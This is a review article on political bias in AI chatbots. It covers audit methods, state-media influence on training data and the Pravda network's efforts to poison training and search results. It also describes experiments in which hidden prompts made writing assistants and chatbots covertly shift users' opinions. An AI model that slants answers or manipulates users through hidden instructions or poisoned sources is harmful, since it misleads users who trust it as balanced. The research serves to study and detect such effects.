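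In one example, GPT-5.5 listed many harms of Christianity when asked to criticise the religion. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and instead offered a critique of particular laws and movements.

Their second score, Helpfulness Consistency, is misnamed. The judge rates each answer on its own and the researchers average the ratings, so a model that is equally unhelpful to both sides gets a low score. The choice of pairs is also debatable, because Obama and Reagan had different records in office and accurate assessments of them need not be equally harsh.

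### Who rates the answers

Some researchers ask ordinary people whether chatbots seem slanted. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly see a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the result. These ratings, like those in Stray's study, measure perceived slant, which matters for trust, but they don't test accuracy.

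People can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so most large audits use LLM judges. Anthropic's test used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which agreed with GPT-5 about even-handedness on 92% of a sample, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. But two models that learned from similar text may have the same blind spots, so their agreement doesn't show that their grades are accurate.

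According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two judges sometimes disagreed because GPT-5 passed a pair in which one answer politely said only that the issue was complex, while Claude marked such pairs as uneven. The gap between the judges was largest for Llama 4, which had the lowest score in the main test, so the choice of judge may explain some of its low score.

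Researchers can check a judge against human ratings, as Röttger and colleagues did with 500 answers from a pilot study. Their judge, Llama 3.1 70B, usually erred by confusing "only" with "mostly" favourable or unfavourable answers, and it almost never mistook support for opposition. The judge was about as accurate on 900 answers from the main test. However, Llama 3.1 70B was also one of the ten models they tested, the same overlap that weakened Xu and colleagues' comparison with training data. GPT-5.5 was also both judge and test subject in Phan and colleagues' main results, although they report that other judges ranked the models in the same order.

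### Whether chatbots have stable positions

Much of the dispute over audits is about validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) showed that a model's answers to the Political Compass often change when researchers rephrase the statements. Models also often took different positions in multiple-choice tests than when they could answer freely. A "left-libertarian" result might therefore depend on the format of the test as much as on the model.

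In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested whether politically loaded words predictably affect models' answers. They asked ten models about ten topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, using pairs of questions that differed only in a contested term, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Answers moved towards the side associated with the term, and in some pairs the model switched sides altogether. Switches were more common in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, than in closed ones.

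| Pairs in which the model switched sides | Multiple choice | Free text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

Models varied widely around the averages. In the multiple-choice format, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three LLM judges, all of which were also among the models they tested, and the free-text figure for open-weight models ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the judge. The effect of wording on the average answer was more robust, since it appeared with every judge.

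Some of the changes may be reasonable, because contested terms can carry different assumptions and replacing one can slightly change the question. The researchers also tried questions with explicit political premises, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy. These had a larger effect. The average difference was 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for terms alone.

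A model's answers can vary with the wording and still favour one side on average. Debevc and colleagues deliberately varied the format and still found that most models leaned left and libertarian. IssueBench avoids the objection to multiple-choice tests because the models write freely in response to many different requests. It found all ten models closer to Democrats on the issues it could compare.

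Journalists have reached a similar conclusion. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports on a Washington Post test of six models in which GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers. Even Grok and Gab's Arya, which their makers present as conservative alternatives, leaned left more often than not. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, presenting both sides in 93% of cases.

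Several methods with different weaknesses find that chatbots lean in the same direction, at least for American politics. Estimates of the size of the lean differ depending on the model, the issue and the definition of balance. An average lean also doesn't predict what a chatbot will write to a user who phrases a question in partisan terms.

### Hidden bias and training for consistency

A model may also pass a test because the test is too direct. Bai and colleagues (2025) found that language models that pass explicit tests of social bias can still make biased associations. *Aligned but Blind* reports the same pattern in Llama 3 70B. Phan and colleagues cite a related finding by Hofmann and others that models explicitly rejected racism but made racist decisions about speakers based on their dialect.

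Phan and colleagues think political slant works in the same way. Each answer may look defensible, and the bias becomes visible only when someone compares how the model treats both sides. They therefore trained a model, Qwen3-14B, to be consistent, using about 1,000 prompts. For each topic in one half of the training, a language model first wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer. A judge then placed each of Qwen's answers on a scale between the two. The reward was

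*r* = *r*(balance) × *r*(helpfulness),

where the first factor is highest at the midpoint of the scale. Because the two factors are multiplied, an evasive answer earns little even if it is perfectly balanced. In the other half of the training, the reward depended only on helpfulness.

The framing score rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, higher than any commercial model scored in Phan and colleagues' comparison. On Anthropic's test, which they had not used in training, the score rose from 82% to 98%. They also tried the even-handedness instructions from Anthropic's published system prompt on Claude models, which improved the framing score but reduced helpfulness by about as much.

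The training's weak point is that it treats the midpoint between left-leaning and right-leaning samples as balanced. If the left-leaning samples are milder than the right-leaning ones, that midpoint lies to the right of centre, and the model will learn to stay there. The training also covers only single answers, so it may not prevent a slant that builds up over a long conversation.

### Why an audit can't identify the cause

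Phan and colleagues changed Qwen's political behaviour without touching its pretraining data, so we cannot safely infer what is in a model's pretraining data from its behaviour. The models tested in IssueBench, for example, overwhelmingly supported same-sex marriage. They may have learned this from the views in their pretraining text, but Röttger and colleagues point out that OpenAI also instructs its models to "encourage fairness and kindness", which could produce the same answers.

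The ten models in IssueBench had nearly identical stances on most issues. These stances, like the shared stereotypes in *StereoTales*, could come from either pretraining or post-training. To isolate a cause, researchers have to change it and keep everything else the same.

| Possible cause of a slant | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Two models trained on different text but otherwise in the same way |
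| Post-training | The same model before and after post-training |
| System prompt | The same model with and without the instructions |
| Web search | The same questions with search switched on and off |
| Cues from the user | The same question in different words, or with different information about the user |

An outsider can often test for the effects of search and user cues. Testing the effect of a system prompt is harder because it requires access to the model without the company's instructions. The first two comparisons require the developer's cooperation or a model whose earlier versions are public.

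Telling a chatbot about a user's politics can change its answers substantially. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues put a short biography of an imaginary user before each question. Answers to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points out of five for Claude Haiku 5.5 and by 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of these prompts, and failed more often when the user was conservative. The researchers left Gemini out of this analysis, although unequal refusals are also a form of slant.

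*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) had seven open-weight models answer the Political Compass test as 200,000 different characters. The largest models' answers covered up to 49% of the compass. In ordinary use, a chatbot with memory may have picked up similar cues from a user's earlier conversations, so CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) had people question their own accounts with memory on and off.

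### Slant that arrives through search

In September 2026, two news researchers warned in Politico magazine that chatbots were giving voters "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries", as quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026). The article drew on an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of 168 answers from seven chatbots cited at least one site that looks like a local newspaper but has political ties. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

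Pretraining data can't have supplied the latest news in these answers. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) explain in *Inside AI's election news diet* that a model's training ends well before polling day, so it has to get current information about a race from web pages. Training may still influence which pages it chooses. When they traced the sources that five models used for the 2026 Senate races, Grok favoured the New York Times and Claude relied on Wikipedia. Comparing a model's answers with search on and off would therefore measure the combined effect of the pages and how the model selects them.

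NewsGuard's figure counts citations, but an answer can cite a partisan site for the date of a debate without adopting its politics. The figure also needs a baseline, since voters who use an ordinary search engine may find the same sites. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with search engines on foreign propaganda. AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them, and the chatbots failed less often than the search engines when tested with false claims.

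OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation because separate systems find and select the sources. A chatbot could therefore score well on that test and still pass on the slant of the pages it retrieves.

### When data and guardrails pull apart

Guardrails, the rules and training that restrict what a model may answer, can work against the influence of its training data. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) had four models rate six world leaders from 1 to 5. The models were DeepSeek from China, Mistral from France, and Grok and GPT-4o from the United States.

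The results did not fit simple national favouritism. All four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy favourably, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump unfavourably. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, but consistently below Macron, and slightly below neutral on human rights. It rated Taiwan and Japan highest among the countries and regions in the survey. Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did.

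Chang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek absorbed Western views from its training data, which the company says was almost half English. It rated Xi and China more highly when they asked in Chinese. They saw signs of guardrails in the reasoning that DeepSeek writes before it answers. In one case, the reasoning described a question about Xi as "highly sensitive" and included a plan to avoid commenting on his domestic policies. Its final answer expressed firm support for his leadership.

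In a further experiment with similar results, the researchers assigned DeepSeek and GPT-4o an opinion of each leader, from very unfavourable to very favourable, and asked whether they agreed with false statements about that leader. The better the assigned opinion, the more the models agreed with flattering falsehoods, such as the claim that Putin rides bears. A worse opinion generally made DeepSeek more willing to accept false attacks, but it rejected attacks on Xi and Macron whatever its assigned opinion. Chang and colleagues attribute the result for Xi to censorship. They are less sure about Macron, but mention positive news coverage as a possible reason.

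The audit makes a conflict between training data and guardrails plausible but doesn't measure either. DeepSeek's written reasoning is not a copy of its instructions, and the model could have learned from Chinese text that questions about leaders are sensitive. The difference between languages is also ambiguous, because a question in Chinese may bring out associations from Chinese text or trigger stricter rules.

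*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) separates the effect of the prompt's language from that of the model's origin, using 36,000 prompts on 60 political issues in English and Chinese. Language mattered more on issues related to China, especially sovereignty and human rights, while the model's origin mattered more on American governance and foreign policy. Waight and colleagues also compared languages in their work on Chinese state media. Comparing languages within the same model can rule out explanations that apply equally in both languages. To separate the effect of Chinese training text from that of Chinese guardrails, researchers would also have to compare the same model before and after post-training in each language.

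## State-controlled media in training data: six linked studies

In *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that a government that controls its country's media can make AI models more favourable to it without owning or regulating them, because its messages end up in their training data. They base this argument on six studies, which include a comparison of datasets, a training experiment and several audits of chatbots. Five of the studies concern China, and the sixth compares 37 other countries.

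The Chinese studies use two collections of what the researchers call state-coordinated media. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier project traced to scripts from the central government. These articles appeared in both Communist Party and commercial newspapers. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches its users Xi Jinping's political ideas.

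### Official text in an open dataset

In Study 1, the researchers looked for these articles in CulturaX, an open multilingual dataset. Its text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. For each of the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, they counted every sequence of five words and compared the counts with those of the state-coordinated articles. The measure was cosine similarity,

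sim(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

where *a* and *b* list how often each sequence occurs in the two documents. If two documents each contain 100 different sequences and have 20 in common, their similarity is 20 / (10 × 10) = 0.2. Waight and colleagues counted a similarity of 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One thought that 86% of them involved copying, from each other or from a shared source, and the other put the figure at 95%.

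More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. The rate was similar for documents that mention football or the weather. For documents that name Chinese leaders or political institutions, it ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the name.

The matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own website by 41 to 1. But this ratio counts copies of state articles on any website and leaves out copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text the same way they had searched for the state articles, the ratio fell to 12 to 1.

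Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so a developer who removed those sites from the training data would miss most of the official text. Most matches share only some passages with a state article, and many probably contain standard official phrases that spread across the Chinese internet without anyone ordering it. Study 1 therefore shows that official language is common in Chinese web text about politics, but not that ChatGPT or Claude learned from it.

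### Testing what commercial models have memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data secret, so Study 2 looked for traces of it in their models' outputs. Language models can reproduce some of the text they learned from, especially passages that occur many times. A memorisation test gives a model the beginning of a passage and checks whether the model continues it with the real ending.

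The researchers selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were most characteristic of state-coordinated media and about as many that were most characteristic of other Chinese web text. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase, with the temperature at 0, and compared the completion with the real ending:

distance = (number of characters to insert, delete or replace) / (length of the longer text).

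A phrase counted as memorised if the distance was below 0.4, so a model could get up to seven characters wrong in a 20-character ending.

The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. The comparison is demanding because the published examples of the other phrases are mostly boilerplate, such as notices that an article represents only its author's views. A model might also guess a predictable ending without having seen the phrase before. To check for this, Waight and colleagues measured how much the continuations of each opening varied in CulturaX. The state phrases were less predictable than the others.

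But slogans also circulate outside state media, so a model that completes one may not have learned it from a state article. The researchers therefore also took 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, and randomly picked three consecutive sentences from each. They gave five models the first half of each passage. Between them, the models completed 37 different passages, and Claude 3 Opus completed 26 of these.

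Some of these passages are formulaic, such as Xi's message of condolence after the 2020 explosion in Beirut, which a model could partly reconstruct from similar messages. Others are harder to explain that way. For example, three models completed a 2015 report on an interest rate cut, including the new rates of 5.1% for loans and 2.25% for deposits. This is good evidence that the models learned from state-scripted text, but it doesn't show how much of it was in their training data, which websites it came from, or whether it affected the opinions in their output.

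### Training a model on scripted news

Study 3 tested whether such text can change a model's answers. The researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They trained three versions, each on a different set of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, with similar topics, dates and lengths
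- general web text from CulturaX, excluding documents that resembled state-coordinated media

The researchers trained each version on 64,000 examples and saved a copy after every 6,400. They gave all the copies the same brief post-training in English, then asked them in Chinese 144 questions about China. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a model trained without the extra Chinese text.

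With only 6,400 scripted articles, the newly trained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Training on the other two sets also made the model's answers more favourable, but less so. The answers to one question after training on all 64,000 examples show how large the differences could be.

| Extra training text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
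| General web text | Yes, and the Communist Party leads the government |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

Not every answer changed this much. When the researchers asked whether Chinese local elections were fair, even the model without extra Chinese text answered that they were fair to a certain extent. The 80% figure measures how often the trained model's answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was.

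The comparison between the three sets matters more than the 80%. All three were in Chinese, so the language alone can't explain why scripted news had the largest effect. Subject matter might explain part of it, because the researchers matched the two sets of news articles only on broad topics such as business or local politics. Within those topics, the scripted articles could still have contained more about national leaders, for example.

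The effect was strongest when the researchers asked questions in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese. It was weaker in English. A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave similar results.

The effect might be weaker in commercial models. In the experiment, the Chinese articles came near the end of training, and the researchers caution in an article for Good Authority that models are more likely to be influenced by recently added documents. The effect also weakened when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese. Companies give their chatbots far more post-training than the researchers did, and if part of it is in Chinese, it may counteract some of the influence of state media.

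### The same questions in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from state media in the same way, they should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. In Study 4, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They then translated the answers into a single language so that raters wouldn't know which language each was originally in. Nine research assistants chose the answer more favourable to the country, leader or institution in question.

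For 70 questions about China, the raters chose the answer to the prompt in Chinese as the more positive one 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, which is not distinguishable from chance. Prompts in Chinese therefore did not make the model more positive about everything.

For many of the questions about other countries, though, most raters agreed on which answer was more favourable. Sometimes it was the answer to the Chinese prompt and sometimes the answer to the English one, so the differences roughly cancelled out in the average of 52.8%. The prompt's language evidently affects what the model writes about other countries too.

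The researchers then used LLM judges to test more models on a larger set of questions. The judges rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear difference for Britain or the United States. Correcting the judges' errors with a sample of human ratings hardly changed the results.

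This method measures only the difference between languages, so it can't detect a slant that a model shows in both. When Waight and colleagues compared the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o directly, DeepSeek was more favourable to China on 99% of the prompts, in English as well as Chinese.

Study 5 repeated the comparison with questions that real people had asked about Xi or the Communist Party. Of these, 822 came from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer websites. Again, all the models answered more favourably in Chinese.

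The researchers also looked at what WildChat users wanted when they raised Chinese politics. Users asked the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay or a work document, in half of the sampled conversations, and sought information or opinions in only 30%. Slanted answers may therefore also reach people who never spoke to the chatbot, through the texts that its users hand in or publish. But none of the six studies measured readers' attitudes, so they provide no evidence that anyone came to think better of the Chinese government.

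### Press freedom in 37 countries

Study 6 tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. The researchers chose 37 countries, such as Sweden, Japan, Turkey and Vietnam, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. National media probably supply much of the text about local politics in these languages. Spanish would not qualify, because newspapers in many countries publish in it.

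For each country, the researchers asked four models about 134 questions on its government, institutions and leaders, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by Reporters Without Borders. The less free a country's press, the more often the models gave more favourable answers in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the models' answers were similar in both languages or somewhat less favourable in the national language.

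To check whether some languages lead a model to write more positively, the researchers asked about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages. If so, the answers about these countries should have followed the same pattern. They mostly didn't, except that models were somewhat more favourable to China in the languages of countries with little press freedom.

GPT-4o judged the answers of OpenAI's models and Claude 3 Opus judged those of Anthropic's, so each judge could have favoured its own company's models. However, GPT-4o gave similar results when it judged the Claude models, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the pattern.

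A larger problem is that press freedom correlates with other national characteristics, such as wealth and the amount of text people publish online. Six of the countries, including Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, have the index's worst rating, and six, including Norway and Denmark, have its best. These groups differ in many ways besides press freedom, so a correlation between countries can't isolate the effect of state control.

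### Other explanations for the language gap

Waight and colleagues accept that each study's results, taken alone, could have other explanations. They argue that state influence on training data best explains all six together. Their argument is reasonable, but at least four alternatives could explain part of the gap.

People who write in Chinese may view their government more favourably than people who write in English, with or without state media. In Study 3, even general Chinese web text made the model more favourable to the government. This result doesn't show whether public opinion or state control is responsible, because censors also remove criticism from the web. The researchers count the effects of censorship as state control, but removing critical text is a different process from adding scripted articles.

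Post-training is another possible explanation. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models refused to criticise governments that restrict political speech more than twice as often as they refused to criticise governments of freer countries. Such refusals would make a model look friendlier to authoritarian governments, but they could come from companies' rules rather than from pretraining text.

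A model may also adapt its answers to what a prompt suggests about the user. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that models changed their answers when told about a user's politics, and a question in Chinese suggests that the user may be Chinese. None of the six studies tested this, although it would be easy to do so by asking the questions in English and describing the user as Chinese.

Finally, the English answers may be slanted as well. The blog flyingpenguin objects that everything the paper writes about Chinese propaganda applies equally to American narratives in English-language sources. This is a fair criticism of treating English as neutral. The 75.3% in Study 4 shows that the answers in the two languages differ, but not whether the Chinese ones are too favourable or the English ones too harsh. The criticism is less damaging to Study 6, because the researchers repeated the test with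 Spanish and Chinese as the reference language instead of English. The pattern held in every case except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese as the reference.

Together, the studies make it likely that state media has slanted commercial models, but without access to the companies' training, they can't show how much of the gap state media accounts for.

### Results for newer models

In 2026 Waight and colleagues repeated Studies 2, 4 and 6 on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and published the results on a companion website. All the newer models were still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

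Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourability in the national language was −0.89, though wealth and other national differences could contribute to it. The 38th country is China, added to the original 37. According to *Cross-National Audit*, the page that describes this replication, China's figure comes from the separate questions in Study 4. Including China probably strengthens the correlation somewhat, because it has very low press freedom and a large gap between languages.

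The replication improved on the original by using a panel of six LLM judges from several companies for most of the new models. But it left out every question that a model had refused to answer in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions, while GPT-5.5 refused only 2.5%. If a model mainly refuses questions that invite criticism of a government, leaving them out makes its slant look smaller than it is.

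The newer models also completed far more of the phrases in the memorisation test, though part of this increase may come from changes to the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the researchers now searched for the correct ending anywhere in a model's reply, instead of only at its beginning as before. They applied this change to old and new models alike, but they allowed the new ones replies of up to 256 tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 64, which gave them more chances to produce a match. They also instructed the new models to continue the text without comment. These changes don't affect the comparison between state phrases and ordinary web text within each model, and the newer models still completed the state phrases at least as often.

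### Deliberate attempts to influence models

Waight and colleagues believe the influence they found has so far been unintentional. Chinese officials scripted news for human readers, and AI developers later collected it along with the rest of the web. Russia appears to be trying to influence models on purpose. According to Riddle, Russia has no globally competitive model of its own, so it can influence Western chatbots only through the text they use. Nobody has yet uncovered a comparable large-scale effort by Iran or North Korea.

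The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of articles with the help of AI. Developers might include these articles in a chatbot's training data, or the chatbot might find them when it searches the web to answer a question.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, investigated the first route. It found 37 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Common Crawl collects roughly two billion items a month, so even if all 40,000 were in a single month's collection, they would make up one item in 50,000. By comparison, one in 61 Chinese documents in CulturaX matched state-coordinated media. DFRLab still expects the Pravda articles to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. This is more plausible for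 obscure subjects, on which there is little other text, than for the war in general.

DFRLab also ran memorisation tests on Llama 3.1 405B, in a version without post-training. It couldn't test Pravda articles, because most of them appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. Older propaganda gave mixed results:

- The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year.
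- It reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.
- It reproduced no articles from Glassbridge, a network of pro-Chinese websites. Their pages load the text with a script that Common Crawl doesn't run, so the archive had saved only empty pages.
- It did reproduce a Chinese state broadcaster's press release that Glassbridge sites had carried, because press releases on those sites don't depend on the script.

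Text that gets into an archive therefore may not get into a model, and technical accidents can determine which propaganda succeeds. These tests show only that a model can repeat a text, not that its answers to questions favour the text's claims.

State media reach chatbot answers more immediately through web search than through training data. FDD (2026), an American think tank, points out that many prominent Western news sites charge readers and block AI companies from collecting their articles, while state media are free and open. Chatbots therefore often send their users to state media. Waight and colleagues make the same argument about training data. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported one such case in July. In NPR's test of foreign propaganda, chatbots did better than search engines, but the AI summaries that appear above search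 results did worse.

Estimates of how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda vary widely. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get around safety filters, and for counting answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation. In their own test of four chatbots, 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% referred to a Pravda site, usually with a warning or while disputing the claim.

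*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) used a much larger sample of nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Less than 10% of the answers to questions about Kremlin narratives agreed with those narratives, and the rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. By contrast, GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers.

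| Audit | Questions | Answers that repeated the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | False claims from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions, from widely debunked claims to very obscure ones | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives, from a total of 6,000 questions | Under 10% |
| GDI | Contested claims on topics with little mainstream coverage | 70–71% |

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. GDI deliberately chose topics that reputable news outlets hardly cover, which researchers call data voids. On such topics, a chatbot that searches the web may find little but propaganda. In Alyukov and colleagues' test, almost all references to Pravda sites likewise came in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda articles.

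Alyukov and colleagues conclude that these references result from gaps in reliable information rather than from successful manipulation. But both explanations can be true, because someone who wants to influence chatbots can invent a story that no reputable outlet has covered and be the only source on it. How often this misleads people depends on how often they ask about such stories, which none of these audits measured.

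The audits also don't separate the effects of search from those of training, though the remedies differ. A developer can stop a chatbot from retrieving a propaganda site as soon as someone identifies it. According to DFRLab, only complete retraining can remove the site's material from a model that has learned it. Further post-training may change the model's answers, but the experiments on hidden bias showed that it can leave the underlying association in place.

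## Experiments with AI assistants made biased on purpose

To test whether a chatbot's slant changes users' minds, researchers slant an AI assistant on purpose, usually through hidden instructions, and run a randomised experiment on its users. An audit can detect a slant but can't measure this effect.

The results can't show whether biased training data would produce the slant, because it comes from the researchers' instructions. If the comparison group has no assistant, a difference between the groups could come from using any assistant, slanted or not. Researchers can rule this out by adding a group that uses a neutral assistant or one with the opposite slant.

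### Autocomplete with an opinion

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to discuss whether social media is good for society, on a page that looked like Reddit. A third wrote unaided. The others had an autocomplete tool based on GPT-3, which suggested a continuation about 1.5 seconds after they stopped typing and let them accept it word by word. For half of these users, the researchers gave the model a hidden prompt to explain why social media is good, and for the other half, why it is bad.

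When participants argued strongly against the intended side, GPT-3's suggestions matched their view despite a single hidden prompt. The researchers therefore repeated the instruction just before each participant's latest sentence. Raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences in the tool's suggestions supported the intended side.

People with the favourable tool were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical tool were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Both groups' written opinions differed from the control group's by a Cohen's d of about 0.5. Attitudes shifted less in a survey after the writing task, where 45% of the favourable group said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group (d = 0.22). The critical tool shifted answers in the opposite direction (d = 0.19). Because the shifts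 were in opposite directions, the mere presence of an assistant can't explain both.

Jakesch and colleagues asked participants after the task what they had thought before it, because asking beforehand might have made people feel committed to their first answer. The tool affected even these recollections, by 14% of a standard deviation.

The same research group then studied more contested issues. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, Science Advances, March 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. The researchers preregistered both, recording their plans in advance so that they could not pick a convenient analysis later.

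In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which was instructed to favour such tests. A third group had no autocomplete but read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. The survey that followed mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise the study's purpose.

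In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions now came from GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the issue. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example from an essay on the death penalty. The participant typed "In my view," and the tool suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

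In the first experiment, people who used the slanted tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group, on a scale from 1 to 5. The standard deviation on such a scale is at most about 2, which happens when half the people choose 1 and the other half choose 5, so the shift is a Cohen's d of at least about 0.2. With a more ordinary standard deviation of 1.2, d would be about 0.4. In the second experiment, users moved from their earlier opinions towards the tool's side, while people who wrote unaided did not.

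Even the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words ended up closer to the tool's position than the control group. These users were not a random group, so the comparison could be misleading. But in the 2023 experiment, users who probably disagreed with the tool accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true here, self-selection should have left those who accepted nothing further from the tool's position than the control group.

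About three-quarters of users called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the tool had influenced their thinking. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of users who shared the tool's opinion and 30% of those who disagreed with it found its suggestions unbalanced.

### Partisan chatbots

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans and randomly gave each a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot based on GPT-3.5. They created the slant by adding hidden text before each message. Participants learned only at the end that the chatbot might be biased.

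In one task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics before and after discussing them with the chatbot. One topic, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve), had more support among conservatives. The other, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, which protects wildlife, had more support among liberals. Most participants began by asking the chatbot what the topic was.

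The researchers estimated a coefficient β for each chatbot. Its exponential, *e*^β, is the factor by which the chatbot multiplied the odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction, compared with the neutral version. A value of *e*^β below 1 means a shift in the liberal direction, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Participants and chatbot | Conservative-backed topic | Liberal-backed topic |
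|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | 2.7* | 4.2* |
| Republicans, conservative chatbot | 1.2 | 4.1* |
| Democrats, liberal chatbot | 0.4* | 1.0 |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | 0.5* | 1.2 |

Three of the four comparisons in which the chatbot opposed the user's party were significant, so party loyalty offered little protection. That may be because many Democrats probably don't know their party's position on covenant marriage. Fisher and colleagues also write that people shifted more when the chatbot shared their politics. Their opinion results don't support this, since only two of those four comparisons were significant and the conservative chatbot had the largest effect, on Democrats.

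The liberal chatbot had no significant effect on the liberal-backed topics. Fisher and colleagues explain that the neutral version had already moved both parties in the liberal direction, which left little room for a further shift. The model's default slant could have caused that earlier shift, but people might also become more supportive of a wildlife law once they know what it does.

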